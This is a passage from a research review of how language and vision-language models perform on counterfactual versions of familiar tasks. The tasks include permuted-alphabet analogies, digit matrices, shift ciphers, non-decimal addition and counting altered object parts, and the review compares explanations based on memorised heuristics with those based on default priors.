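People's accuracy was steady only on the simplest problems. When the new string also differed in form from the example, as i i j j k k l l does from a b c d, human accuracy averaged 35.8 percent and GPT-4's averaged 27.1 percent. On these problems, people also did much worse with symbols than with letters.

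### The reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the permuted alphabet adds an auxiliary demand, because solving such a problem requires converting letters into their positions in the alphabet by counting along a list. Language models were known to count badly, so the low scores might reflect only poor counting.

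They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without any hint, it usually wrote code that looked up the position of each letter. In the example above, b f z t → b f z n becomes 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10, and p d i c becomes 21 22 23 24, so the answer is 21 22 23 25, or p d i s. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

Many of GPT-4's remaining mistakes were also reasonable. In one problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, and the string to change is h r q a j. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the problem's rearranged alphabet, which gives j r q a h. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 (46 percent) followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39 percent of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell had analyzed. The journal version of the paper (Webb, Holyoak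 and Lu, 2025) gives 38 percent for GPT-4.

The journal version also adds a control in which the researchers told the code-writing model not to use code. It scored 22.5 percent, almost the same as ordinary GPT-4 at 21.7 percent, so the improvement came from the code and not from some other difference between the two systems. Step-by-step reasoning without code helped GPT-4 a little but left it well below human accuracy.

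But besides counting, the code turned a problem about an unfamiliar alphabet into one about ordinary whole numbers, much as a model can add in base 9 by converting to base 10 and back. A model with heuristics only for familiar sequences could solve the converted problem. Webb and colleagues acknowledge the conversion but reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them in familiar terms.

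That is a fair defense of GPT-4 combined with its code. The combined system takes the alphabet as an input and did equally well with a second permuted alphabet, so it seems to have a general procedure for these problems. The result is much weaker evidence of what GPT-4 could do without code, which is what the original gap measured.

Scores by problem type also suggest that the code helped mainly where numbers help. In the 2024 version, with steps of one letter, GPT-4 with code solved 37 of 40 problems that required extending a sequence, moving a letter forward or back, or deleting a repeated letter. It solved only 6 of 20 sorting problems and none of the 20 that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. Those two types also produced 22 of the 23 errors that followed an alternative rule, so some of the low scores reflect ambiguous puzzles. We can learn almost nothing from the 46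 percent figure about GPT-4's errors on the other four types.

### Two results that the reply has to explain

Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models could find neighboring letters in the altered alphabets. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly. It named the previous letter correctly 97 percent of the time when letters had moved, and every time when they hadn't. Lewis and Mitchell argue that the simplest problems require only this ability. A solver doesn't need to know that c is the 24th letter of the permuted alphabet to see that s follows it.

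The checks do show that "requires counting" is too strong for problems with steps of one, but they don't test the whole problem. A model asked for the letter after t only has to find t in the list and copy the next letter. In the puzzle, it has to recognize without prompting that n is the letter after t. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the permuted alphabet, it was right only 10.8 percent of the time, even though the letters were never more than two places apart. So a model could pass the check and still have trouble working out the rule.

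That 10.8 percent is suspiciously low for a counting problem, since random guessing among the possible distances would be right about 20 percent of the time. A model that measured distances in the ordinary alphabet would almost always be wrong, so a default prior might explain the score better than poor counting does. Checking the wrong answers would help settle this, because distances from the ordinary alphabet would be easy to recognize.

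The digit matrices are harder for the reply to explain. A simple one has the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 followed by a blank, and the answer is 6. In the original test, the blank was always in the bottom right-hand corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random cell and left everything else the same. In a separate test, they kept the blank in the corner and replaced the digits with symbols. The accuracy, in percent, was:

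| Version | Humans | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Blank moved | 77.1 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Symbols in place of digits | 70.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 |

GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants on the original puzzles, but its score fell 33 points when only the blank moved. The puzzles have no alphabet to count through, and GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions, so poor counting can't be the general explanation for these drops. Unfamiliar symbols can't be the general explanation either, because replacing the digits with symbols barely affected the scores on these puzzles. However, Lewis and Mitchell left out the puzzles in which digits go up or down from that test, because their symbols had no order.

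A different auxiliary demand might still explain the drop. When the blank comes last, the answer is the next piece of text, which is what a language model learns to predict. When the blank comes earlier, the model has to use the cells after it and then give the answer out of order. Researchers could test this by rearranging the rows and columns of the same puzzle so that the blank comes last again. If GPT-4's accuracy recovered, the blank's position would have caused the drop.

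The two sides also disagree about what belongs to analogical reasoning. Webb and colleagues treat finding positions in the alphabet as preparation for the analogy. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) instead interprets the drop in performance on new alphabets as a problem with retrieval, abstraction and re-representation (recasting a problem in a more useful form). On that view, coping with the new alphabet is part of the ability under test. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues consider it unsettled whether auxiliary demands explain the difference between people and models.

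### Children and newer models

The GPT models in this dispute are now outdated. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 before Lewis and Mitchell finished their experiments, and the two researchers chose not to test step-by-step prompts or models trained to reason. The GPT scores therefore don't measure how well current systems perform.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, tested somewhat newer models and added a group of children aged seven to nine. Everyone solved the same kinds of letter-string problems in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of keyboard symbols. The average scores, in percent, were:

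| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children with the Latin alphabet and 19 points lower with symbols. The children's scores hardly changed between the two versions. They were already getting more than a third of the Latin problems wrong, so their scores should have dropped if the symbols had made the problems harder for everyone.

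Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models directly which letter comes one or two places before or after a given letter. The models were worse at two places than at one, which supports Webb and colleagues' reply for problems with larger steps. But Claude 3.5 did well on these questions in all three alphabets, and its analogy score still fell from 68 to 46 percent. When Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule separately, the models had no trouble repeating symbols but often failed to find the previous symbol or the one two places ahead. Evidently, being able to find a neighboring symbol when asked was not enough for the models to use it in an analogy.

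The conditions differed slightly for children and models. The children saw the Greek letters, while the models were given their names, such as "alpha" and "beta". The models also had to answer within 10 tokens, too few to write out any reasoning first, while the children could look at the list of symbols for as long as they liked.

Moving backward through an alphabet can be difficult for small models even when the alphabet is familiar. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gave a Gemma model two worked examples in which the first letter of a string changed to the previous letter of the ordinary alphabet. The model got the changed letter right only 23.6 percent of the time, although it copied the unchanged last letter perfectly. Comparisons between alphabets should therefore use the same mix of rules for each, or harder rules alone could create a gap.

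Tests of reasoning models have not resolved the dispute. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, used puzzles similar to digit matrices. On a modified version, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6 to 17.0 percent and DeepSeek R1 from 80.6 to 23.2 percent. But the modified puzzles were also harder, with longer rules, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the solver was seeing, so the drops don't favor either reading.

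In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) found that people reliably solved puzzles based on distant analogies, such as one between a physical phenomenon and a pattern on a grid, while a range of language models did clearly worse. These puzzles have no default version, so the result shows a difference between people and models but not a gap between default and counterfactual versions of a task.

### What a human comparison group can control for

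A human comparison group helps reveal problems with the test itself. If people do as well on the counterfactual version as on the default one, the instructions are probably clear and the changed problem isn't much harder for a solver who can handle both. Hodel and West used their students this way. The group also helps establish which answer counts as right, because letter-string puzzles often fit more than one rule.

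Comparing how much the model's and humans' scores change between the default and counterfactual versions is more useful than comparing the scores themselves. Hodel and West point out that adults would probably beat children on these puzzles, and nobody would conclude that children can't reason by analogy. Human scores also depend on who takes the test. Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better on the simplest problems in the ordinary alphabet than the students in the original study. When the blank moved in the digit matrices, GPT-4's score fell by 33 points and the human participants' score rose by about 6, a difference of about 39 points.

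Subtracting the human gap removes the effect of extra difficulty only if that difficulty affects people and models equally. Counting a short list is easy for most adults but was hard for GPT-4, and the same may be true of giving an answer out of order. Testing people can't reveal a step that is hard only for models, however many people take part. Measuring the difficulty of such a step requires testing the model on it alone, in the same format as the full problem, or removing it and seeing whether the gap closes.

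People also usually have more time. Lewis and Mitchell's participants had 20 to 30 minutes for 14 letter puzzles and two attention checks, while the GPT models had to answer immediately. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse on counterfactual tasks under a strict time limit, but would recover if they had time to think and revise. This is a hypothesis about human competence, as opposed to performance, and they did not test any people. A fairer comparison would either limit people's time or let the models reason before answering.

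Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a counterfactual version that is easier than the default. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) rewrote popular riddles so that the literal answer was correct. To invent an example, the answer to "What has hands but can't clap?" is a clock, while the answer to "What has hands and can clap?" is a person. The study tested nine leading models and 100 people. The altered riddles were easier than the real ones for people but harder for the models. In 90.8 percent of their errors on the altered riddles, the models looked for a clever answer where a plain one would do. Extra difficulty is unlikely to explain that gap, since the altered riddles require less ingenuity. A default prior explains it much better, because a model that can solve real riddles can presumably also answer a plain question.

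## What errors and frequency effects reveal

Accuracy counts all wrong answers alike. If the prompt asks for 27 + 62 in base 9, a model that answers 89 has probably added in base 10, while one that answers 101 has probably made a slip in the right-hand column. Researchers can learn more if they sort errors by likely cause and check which items a model gets wrong.

*MatheMagic* (2025) sorts errors this way. The test changes the rules of arithmetic, shows a model examples of the new rules, and counts how often the model's answer would be correct under the standard rules. Less capable models still often gave standard answers after many examples. The paper attributes this to memorized arithmetic, though errors that match the default answer fit either reading.

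Shift ciphers allow a finer test because the researcher can separately vary how common the cipher is, how far each letter moves and how probable the decoded text is.

### One word in two ciphers

Rot-13, short for "rotate by 13", moves each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet and carries on from a after z. Rot-2 moves each letter two places. The word "stay" becomes "fgnl" in rot-13 and "uvca" in rot-2. To decode either one, move every letter back again, using its position in the alphabet:

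| Cipher | First letter | Second letter | Third letter | Fourth letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | f (6) → s (19) | g (7) → t (20) | n (14) → a (1) | l (12) → y (25) |
| Rot-2 | u (21) → s (19) | v (22) → t (20) | c (3) → a (1) | a (1) → y (25) |

In both rows, the decoder subtracts the shift from the letter's position and adds 26 if the result is below 1. This is a general procedure that takes the shift as an input.

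Rot-13 also has a shortcut. Because 13 is half of 26, rot-13 swaps letters in pairs, such as a with n and b with o. Someone who has memorized the 13 pairs can encode and decode rot-13 without being able to use any other shift. Relying on memorized pairs would be a default-specific heuristic, with rot-13 as the default version and rot-2 as the counterfactual one.

### How common the cipher is

McCoy and colleagues estimated from a large collection of web text that rot-13 is about 60 times more common online than rot-2. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decode 100 sentences from a news site at each of the 25 possible shifts. The prompt named the shift and gave an example but did not ask the models to work step by step.

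GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of the sentences in rot-1, 76 percent in rot-3 and 51 percent in rot-13, the three most common shifts. It scored 2 percent in rot-2 and less than 3 percent in every other cipher. GPT-3.5 scored 21 percent in rot-13 and zero in all the rest. Difficulty can't explain why a model decodes shifts of one and three but not two. Frequency doesn't fully explain the scores either, since rot-13 is by far the most common shift, yet GPT-4 scored lower on it than on rot-1 or rot-3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents from the collection they searched.

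The same thing happened when GPT-4 sorted words. It scored 80 percent in alphabetical order and 32 percent in reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending (82 percent) and descending (80 percent) order, which are about equally common, so working backward isn't hard in itself.

Both readings can explain these results, as they can the results for common and rare number bases. GPT-4 may have learned separate mappings for only three ciphers, or it may have had a general procedure but a weaker grasp of what "rot-2" means. The second explanation works only if GPT-4's priors overrode the instruction almost every time.

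If a prior explains the gap, GPT-4's errors in rot-2 show that the prior is for probable text rather than for the default cipher, rot-13. A model that used rot-13 on "uvca" would answer "hipn", and whole sentences would come out as gibberish. GPT-4's wrong answers were mostly English words. For "Well, if they don't come, so be it", it gave "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". In base-9 addition, the two priors are hard to tell apart because 89 is both the base-10 answer and the most common one.

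### How probable the answer is

McCoy and colleagues also kept the cipher fixed at rot-13 and varied the sentences. The first set contained ordinary sentences, the second had some of the original words replaced with unlikely ones, and the third had the words of the second set in scrambled order. GPT-4's accuracy was 51 percent on the ordinary sentences and 13 percent on the scrambled ones.

The letters move the same way in all three sets, so a reliable procedure would do equally well on each. The drop fits the Bayesian argument that a model favors common text when it can't decode the input with certainty. The errors also leaned toward likelier text, as this argument predicts. When McCoy and colleagues changed a sentence to end in "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Across 100 sentences, each with one such change, both models gave the likelier sentence more often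 than the correct one.

Memorizing how common words look in rot-13 probably helped GPT-4, but it can't fully explain the results, because accuracy rose with probability across the three sets and the last two contain the same words. GPT-4 also encoded only 21 percent of ordinary sentences correctly, even though encoding uses the same 13 pairs of letters as decoding. The main difference is that the right answer in encoding is gibberish. Gibberish also takes more tokens to write, which creates more chances for error, so the prior may not account for all of the 30-point difference.

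An effect of output probability is therefore good evidence for the prior that the suppressed-procedure reading assumes. It isn't evidence for the general procedure that the reading also assumes, because a model that knew only the rot-13 pairs could be influenced in the same way. Some of GPT-4's answers in rot-10 were famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Correcting a rot-10 answer would have taken 68.4 single-character edits on average, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. The rot-10 answers reflected so little of the input that GPT-4 seems to have relied on the prior because it lacked a working procedure.

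### Separating probability, memory and noise

Prabhakar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode single seven-letter words one letter at a time. They sorted the words into five groups by probability, from ordinary words such as "mariner" to strings such as "xcbrouw". They tested 100 words from each group at all 25 shifts, for a total of 12,500 items.

A small calculation puts numbers on the accuracy curves they predicted. Suppose a model decodes by moving along the alphabet one place at a time, and each move succeeds with probability q. If every letter needs m moves, the model gets a seven-letter word right with probability q^(7m). With q = 0.99, a figure chosen only for illustration, the different processes would give these accuracies, in percent:

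| Process | Rot-1 | Rot-4 | Rot-13 | Rot-25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule-following | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Noisy moves, always backward | 93 | 75 | 40 | 17 |
| Noisy moves, in the shorter direction | 93 | 75 | 40 | 93 |
| Memorization alone | fairly high | low | highest | low |

GPT-4's actual curve, with its peak at 13, combined the last two rows. To check that each influence was real, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the odds of a right answer:

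log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁I + β₂O + β₃F + β₄k + β₅ min(k, 26 − k)

P is the probability that GPT-4 decodes the word correctly. I and O are the log probabilities of the coded word and the decoded word, F is how often the shift occurs in web text, and k is the shift. The last term is the number of moves in the shorter direction. An effect of O indicates a prior, an effect of F indicates memorization, and an effect of the last term indicates noisy reasoning. I and k are controls.

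Every factor except *I* had a statistically significant effect. The evidence for memorization depends heavily on rot-13, because rot-1 and rot-3 are easy as well as common. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar patterns.

GPT-4's written steps show more precisely where the prior and memory came in. It wrote out the decoded letters first and then the whole word, and the two often disagreed. These are the results for 100 words in each condition, in percent:

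| Cipher and words | All letters right | Final word right | Letters wrong, word right | Letters right, word wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, probable words | 26 | 53 | 34 | 7 |
| Rot-4, improbable words | 21 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| Rot-13, probable words | 16 | 70 | 55 | 1 |
| Rot-13, improbable words | 16 | 26 | 19 | 9 |

In rot-13, GPT-4 got the letters right equally often for probable and improbable words, but the accuracy of its final answers differed by 44 points between the two. Almost all of the effect of probability therefore arose when GPT-4 combined the letters into a word. The advantage of rot-13 over rot-4 arose at the same step. GPT-4 wrote the letters less accurately in rot-13 than in rot-4, as noisy reasoning predicts, but its final words were more accurate.

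The second row of the table comes closest to showing a suppressed procedure. GPT-4 wrote all the letters of an improbable word correctly 21 times, and then gave a different word in 14 of those cases. But it got the letters right for only about a fifth of the words, so the procedure was weak even before the prior interfered.

GPT-4 also used memory for rot-13. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it had a second route, straight from the coded word to the answer, which let it answer correctly even after getting letters wrong. This route can't have consisted only of memorized words, because it also corrected 19 of the improbable strings, which GPT-4 had presumably never seen encoded. Memorized letter pairs would better explain those corrections. GPT-4 thus seems to have had both a poor general procedure and a good heuristic for rot-13.

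Some of the wrong letters also formed a pattern. A decoder can undo a shift of 21 by moving 21 places back or 5 places forward, and GPT-4 sometimes moved 5 places back. Neither random slips nor a preference for probable words would produce this error so regularly. GPT-4 must have used the shift named in the prompt, because the error depends on it. It might have counted along the alphabet in the wrong direction or read a memorized table the wrong way round, since both would give the same letters.

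Prabhakar and colleagues also replaced the letters with numbers in both the coded text and the answer. GPT-4 became almost perfect, so it could clearly do the arithmetic. But the change removed two obstacles at once, because a list of numbers requires no knowledge of alphabet positions and doesn't resemble any word. When they kept the letters and supplied their positions, accuracy improved but was still highest for a shift of 13.

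### From GPT-4o to reasoning models

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, had GPT-4o decode 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. The accuracy, in percent, was:

| Shift | English words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 28 |
| 6 | 80 | 40 |
| 9 | 68 | 32 |

Musawi and Lu think that GPT-4o had memorized the coded forms of some English words. That is plausible for the popular shift of three, but text with a shift of nine is rare, so a prior toward real words better explains the 36-point difference between real and nonsense words at that shift. On nonsense words, the popular shift gave GPT-4o no advantage, although each text counts for four points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

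GPT-4o was also asked to write a table of letter substitutions before answering. The substitutions were always right, but with a shift of nine it encoded or decoded only 2 percent of the English texts correctly. Producing the mapping and applying it were evidently separate problems, so a low score on a rare cipher doesn't show that a model lacks the mapping.

The next generation of models, trained specifically on reasoning, depends much less on how common the cipher is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o1 and found that output probability still mattered a lot. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. But on the most probable sentences, o1 did about equally well in rot-13 and rot-12, although rot-13 is over 100 times more common. It did better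 in rot-13 only on less probable sentences.

This fits poorly with the heuristics-only reading, which predicts a large drop in a rare cipher whatever the sentence. The suppressed-procedure reading explains it more easily. If o1 was slightly less sure of its decoding in rot-12, it would rely more on its prior, which would cause more errors when the right answer was improbable but not when it was likely.

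A model may also use more reasoning on one version of a task even when its accuracy is the same on both. o1 used far more reasoning tokens on the rare cipher, rot-12, than on the common one, even where its scores were nearly identical. It may have lacked a shortcut for rot-12 and had to work through the letters, or it may have checked its answer more often. OpenAI does not reveal o1's reasoning, so we can't tell which from the token counts.

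*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports that o3-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model, decoded 98.4 percent of words across all 25 shifts at its highest effort setting, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4o. With 25 words per shift, o3-mini made only ten errors in 625 attempts, so frequency could have had very little effect on its accuracy. It could have memorized all 25 ciphers, since that takes only 650 letter substitutions, but a general procedure is at least as plausible. The test used only the most probable group of words, so it can't show whether o3-mini still had a prior toward likely answers.

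### Common bases and longer sums

Wu and colleagues looked for similar effects in their own tasks. Addition gave the clearest results. These are GPT-4's step-by-step scores, in percent, for sums of different lengths, as Wu and colleagues report them:

| Digits | Base 10 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.2 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 87.1 | 56.8 | 32.2 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
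| 4 | 83.4 | 24.0 | 14.6 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

GPT-4 added two-digit numbers more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to base 10. The gap between bases 8 and 9 was wider without step-by-step work, when GPT-4 scored 82.3 percent in base 8 and 23.4 percent in base 9. Writing out the steps improved its scores in bases 9, 11 and 16 but lowered its base-8 score by 22 points. A procedure should benefit from written steps, so this drop suggests that GPT-4 had been recalling many of its base-8 answers, which favors the heuristics-only reading. Alternatively, writing out the calculation may give GPT-4 more chances to slip into base-10 habits, one in each column.

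Base 16 lost its advantage as the sums got longer, and with four-digit numbers, GPT-4 did worse in base 16 than in base 9. GPT-4 again seems to be relying on memory, because two base-16 digits represent one byte, and technical text is therefore full of two-digit base-16 numbers. But base 16 also uses the letters A to F as digits, and GPT-4's accuracy fell just as steeply in base 11, which is uncommon but also uses a letter. On the suppressed-procedure reading, the letters could cause more slips in longer sums.

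Base 9 doesn't use letters as digits, so it gives a cleaner test of how a prior would act. Base-9 accuracy was 39 percent of base-10 accuracy for two-digit sums, 37 percent for three-digit sums and 18 percent for four-digit sums. If a prior acted once per sum, this fraction would stay constant. If it acted in each column, the fraction would fall from 39 percent to about 25 percent at three digits and 15 percent at four. The first prediction fits the three-digit result and the second comes close only at four digits, so neither fits both results. Memorized sums can't explain the scores either, because GPT-4 got one in seven four-digit sums right in base 9, and there are about 34 million such sums.

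### Guitar tunings and maps

In another test, GPT-4 had to say where to put the fingers to play each of 120 chords on a guitar with one or two strings retuned. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one, with an exception for drop-D, a popular tuning that lowers the bottom string from E to D. The scores without step-by-step work were these:

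| Tuning | Change from standard | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EADGBE | none | 47.5 |
| DADGBE (drop-D) | one string by one note | 22.5 |
| EBDGBE | one string by one note | 18.3 |
| FADGBE | one string by one note | 11.7 |
| ECDGBE | one string by two notes | 7.5 |
| ECFGBE | two strings | 1.7 |

Drop-D beat the next best tuning by only five chords, and by only two when GPT-4 worked step by step, so the evidence that its popularity helped is weak. The effect of distance from the default tuning is clearer, but it fits two explanations. GPT-4 may rely on heuristics that work only near the default, or it may start from the default answer and correct it, which takes more corrections when more strings are retuned.

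A simpler cause may be that many guitar chords leave one or more strings silent, and if the retuned string is silent, the standard fingering still works. These agreement items become rarer as more strings change, so a model that ignored the tuning altogether would also do worse when two strings changed. Scoring only the chords whose standard fingering no longer works would remove this effect.

The map task offers a better-matched comparison, because swapping north with south is exactly as hard as swapping east with west. Each reverses one axis. When GPT-4 worked step by step, it scored 71 percent with north and south swapped and 23 percent with east and west swapped. Wu and colleagues point out that graphics programs differ over whether the vertical axis runs up or down, so models have probably seen both versions in code. GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 also did better with north and south swapped, but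 Claude scored 50 percent on that version and 71 percent on the other. Any explanation based on how common the two conventions are online has to account for this exception. As with the ciphers, this kind of frequency effect is compatible with both readings.

### True and false premises

Logic problems can reveal a default prior more directly, because common sense often suggests an answer before any reasoning starts. Wu and colleagues asked each model whether it considered the premises and conclusions of 1,204 problems true, false or uncertain. They then used logistic regression to predict which problems the model would solve. The predictors were the number of premises, the shares of premises the model considered true, false and uncertain, and whether its opinion of the conclusion matched the right answer.

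The right answer depends only on what follows from the premises, so these judgments should not affect a model that reasons from the premises alone. But all four models did better when more of the premises were true and when their judgment of the conclusion matched the answer, and they did worse when more of the premises were false or uncertain. Most of these effects were statistically significant.

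The conclusion has the effect a default prior would have, helping on agreement items and hurting on conflict items. But the same pattern would appear under the heuristics-only reading, in which a model ignores the premises and reports only whether the conclusion is true. The regression also compares different problems, and those with false premises may have been harder for other reasons.

Wu and colleagues avoided that last difficulty by rewriting the premises of the same problems, and GPT-4's score fell by 16 points on the counterfactual version. But they had chosen 81 problems whose premises GPT-4 judged true and whose right answers matched its judgment of the conclusion, so common sense alone would give the right answer to every problem in the default version. A default prior would have raised the default score as well as lowering the counterfactual one, so this gap probably overstates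 how much the prior interferes with GPT-4's reasoning.

GPT-4's counterfactual score of 82.7 percent, on problems with three possible answers, is also far too high for a model that relied on common sense alone. GPT-4 must have used the logical structure of the problems, which favors the suppressed-procedure reading. Wu and colleagues mention that it could have done so without reasoning about the false premises. If the rewriting had turned dogs into headphones, for example, the model could have turned the headphones back into dogs and solved the familiar problem.

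## What changes when the instructions change

Errors alone rarely show whether a model has a general procedure that its prior toward the usual answer overrides. A more direct test is to remind the model that the usual answer may be wrong. The reminder should recover right answers only if the model has a better method it can use.

The reminder must not teach the task, though. A teacher who says "careful, this one is in base 9" hasn't explained how to carry in base 9, whereas a teacher who works through several sums on the board may have done so. Researchers have tried four kinds of changes, and each can add something besides a reminder:

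| Change to the prompt | What else it may add |
|---|---|
| A warning that the usual answer may be wrong | Very little, unless it gives away the right answer |
| A request to name the conflict first | The model's own statement of what is normally true, in a separate step |
| More reasoning before the answer | More steps of computation |
| Worked examples | A method, or a clue to the answers |

A reminder can also make a model drop the usual answer without finding the right one, so it helps to compare the fall in default-answer errors with the rise in right answers. Most of the model's new answers will be right if it has a working procedure, but wrong if it is only guessing.

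### Counting the ears on a rabbit

Some of the best evidence comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of these models on 554 pairs of pictures. An image generator made an ordinary picture of a familiar subject, then a copy with a different number of one part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. People checked every pair. For the rabbit, the question was simply how many ears it had. Every question came with four options, which included the true count and the usual one.

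Unlike a base-9 prompt, which states the base, these prompts didn't mention the change. A model had to notice it in the picture.

The models averaged 91.6 percent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones, a gap of 42 points. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. The human scores come from majority votes among 25 people who had passed a screening test, so a typical person would probably make a few more mistakes. Even so, the altered pictures were clearly easy for people to read.

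On the altered pictures, 77 percent of the models' wrong answers gave the usual count. Random mistakes would have done so only about a third of the time, because each question had three wrong options. The effect didn't depend on having options to choose from. When the models had to complete a sentence with their own number, 46.8 percent of their answers on altered pictures were correct and 39.3 percent were the usual count.

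Every ordinary picture is an agreement item, so a model that recognizes a rabbit can answer "two" without looking at its ears. The 91.6 percent score on ordinary pictures therefore doesn't show that the models can count. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9 percent, but it scored only 47.5 percent on altered ones, below the downloadable models Gemma 4 31B (64.6 percent) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1 percent).

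The altered pictures give a better idea of how well the models count. When the models gave an answer other than the usual count, they were right 81 percent of the time. That figure may overstate their ability, since they probably gave the usual count more often when counting was hard. Accuracy fell from 69 percent for two parts to 20 percent for seven or more. Missing parts were also harder to notice than extra ones. The models gave the usual count for about two-thirds of the pictures with parts removed, but for only 22 to 36 percent of those with parts added.

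Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off for these runs and capped answers at 128 tokens. The scores therefore describe how models answer immediately.

### A warning, a blur and a change of name

Alzahrani and colleagues then repeated the test with a warning that counts might be unrealistic and an instruction to count only what was visible. In another version, they blurred everything except the counted parts. They also switched reasoning on for four of the models. These are the average changes on altered pictures, in percentage points:

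| Change | Models | Usual-count answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | −4.8 | +4.3 |
| Surroundings blurred | 16 | −4.8 | +4.3 |
| Reasoning switched on | 4 | −3.2 | +3.8 |

The warning raised average accuracy to 53.8 percent. People went from 97.5 to 97.8 percent, so they hardly needed it.

Where the warning worked, the models seem to have counted rather than just picked any number except the usual one. The warning had little effect on ordinary pictures, where avoiding the usual count would have been a mistake. Right answers also rose by almost as much as usual-count answers fell. If the models had guessed among the other three options, right answers would have risen by only about 1.6 points.

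However, the warning removed only about one in eight usual-count answers, equivalent to raising the instruction strength, *s*, by about 0.2 in the toy model. This supports the suppressed-procedure reading for a small share of the errors and leaves the rest unexplained.

Blurring makes the subject harder to recognize while keeping the counted parts sharp. The identical gain suggests that recognizing the subject triggers some of the errors. The effect could be larger than 4.3 points, because a sharp leg or feather can still reveal that the subject is a bird.

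Changing the subject's name in the question, for example from "parrot" to "animal", had almost no effect. The models evidently recognized the parrot from the picture, so they didn't need the word to recall the usual count.

### Prompts that hardly help

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, found a much more persistent tendency to give the usual answer. They tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, on altered animals, logos, flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The models correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17 percent, and they gave the usual answer, now wrong, 76 percent of the time. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2 percent.

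Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only the image raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. On the animal pictures, asking them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy from 2.1 to 2.8 percent. Vo and colleagues also showed the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs. The models correctly said no 12 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

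These prompts included an instruction to look carefully but no warning that a count might be unusual. Some of the tasks also required more counting than the task with the rabbit's ears. For example, a standard Go board has 19 lines in each direction, so a model could miscount the lines on an altered board even if it had no prior expectation of 19.

Removing the background had a much bigger effect. The expected wrong answers fell by 41 points, but right answers rose by only 21, so other mistakes rose by about 20. A default prior was clearly one problem, but not the only one. Removing the background also made the objects stand out more, which could have made them easier to count.

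Adding the subject's name to the question mattered more in these tests, lowering accuracy by an average of 4.8 points in the two models. The largest drop was on chess positions, where o4-mini fell from 44 to 16 percent. On animals, the name made no difference, but accuracy there was already close to zero.

A small change of wording worked far better for two Molmo models, whose training included pointing at objects. They can count by pointing, but they don't always do so. When the prompt began "How many", they pointed in 39 percent of cases and answered 29 percent correctly. These figures rose to 63 and 45 percent when the prompt began "Count". The same change raised the five leading models' accuracy by only 1.2 points on average.

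The word "Count" can't have taught the Molmo models to point, so this is a good example of a model failing to use a procedure it has. The models seem to have skipped the procedure rather than used it and ignored the result.

### More time to reason

Extra reasoning can help a model avoid the usual answer, and it can also help with the task itself. In the four models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested with reasoning on, right answers rose by slightly more than answers giving the usual count fell, so reasoning must also have prevented some ordinary miscounts. The gain was small and came from a single run with some randomness in the answers, so the results for individual models could easily change.

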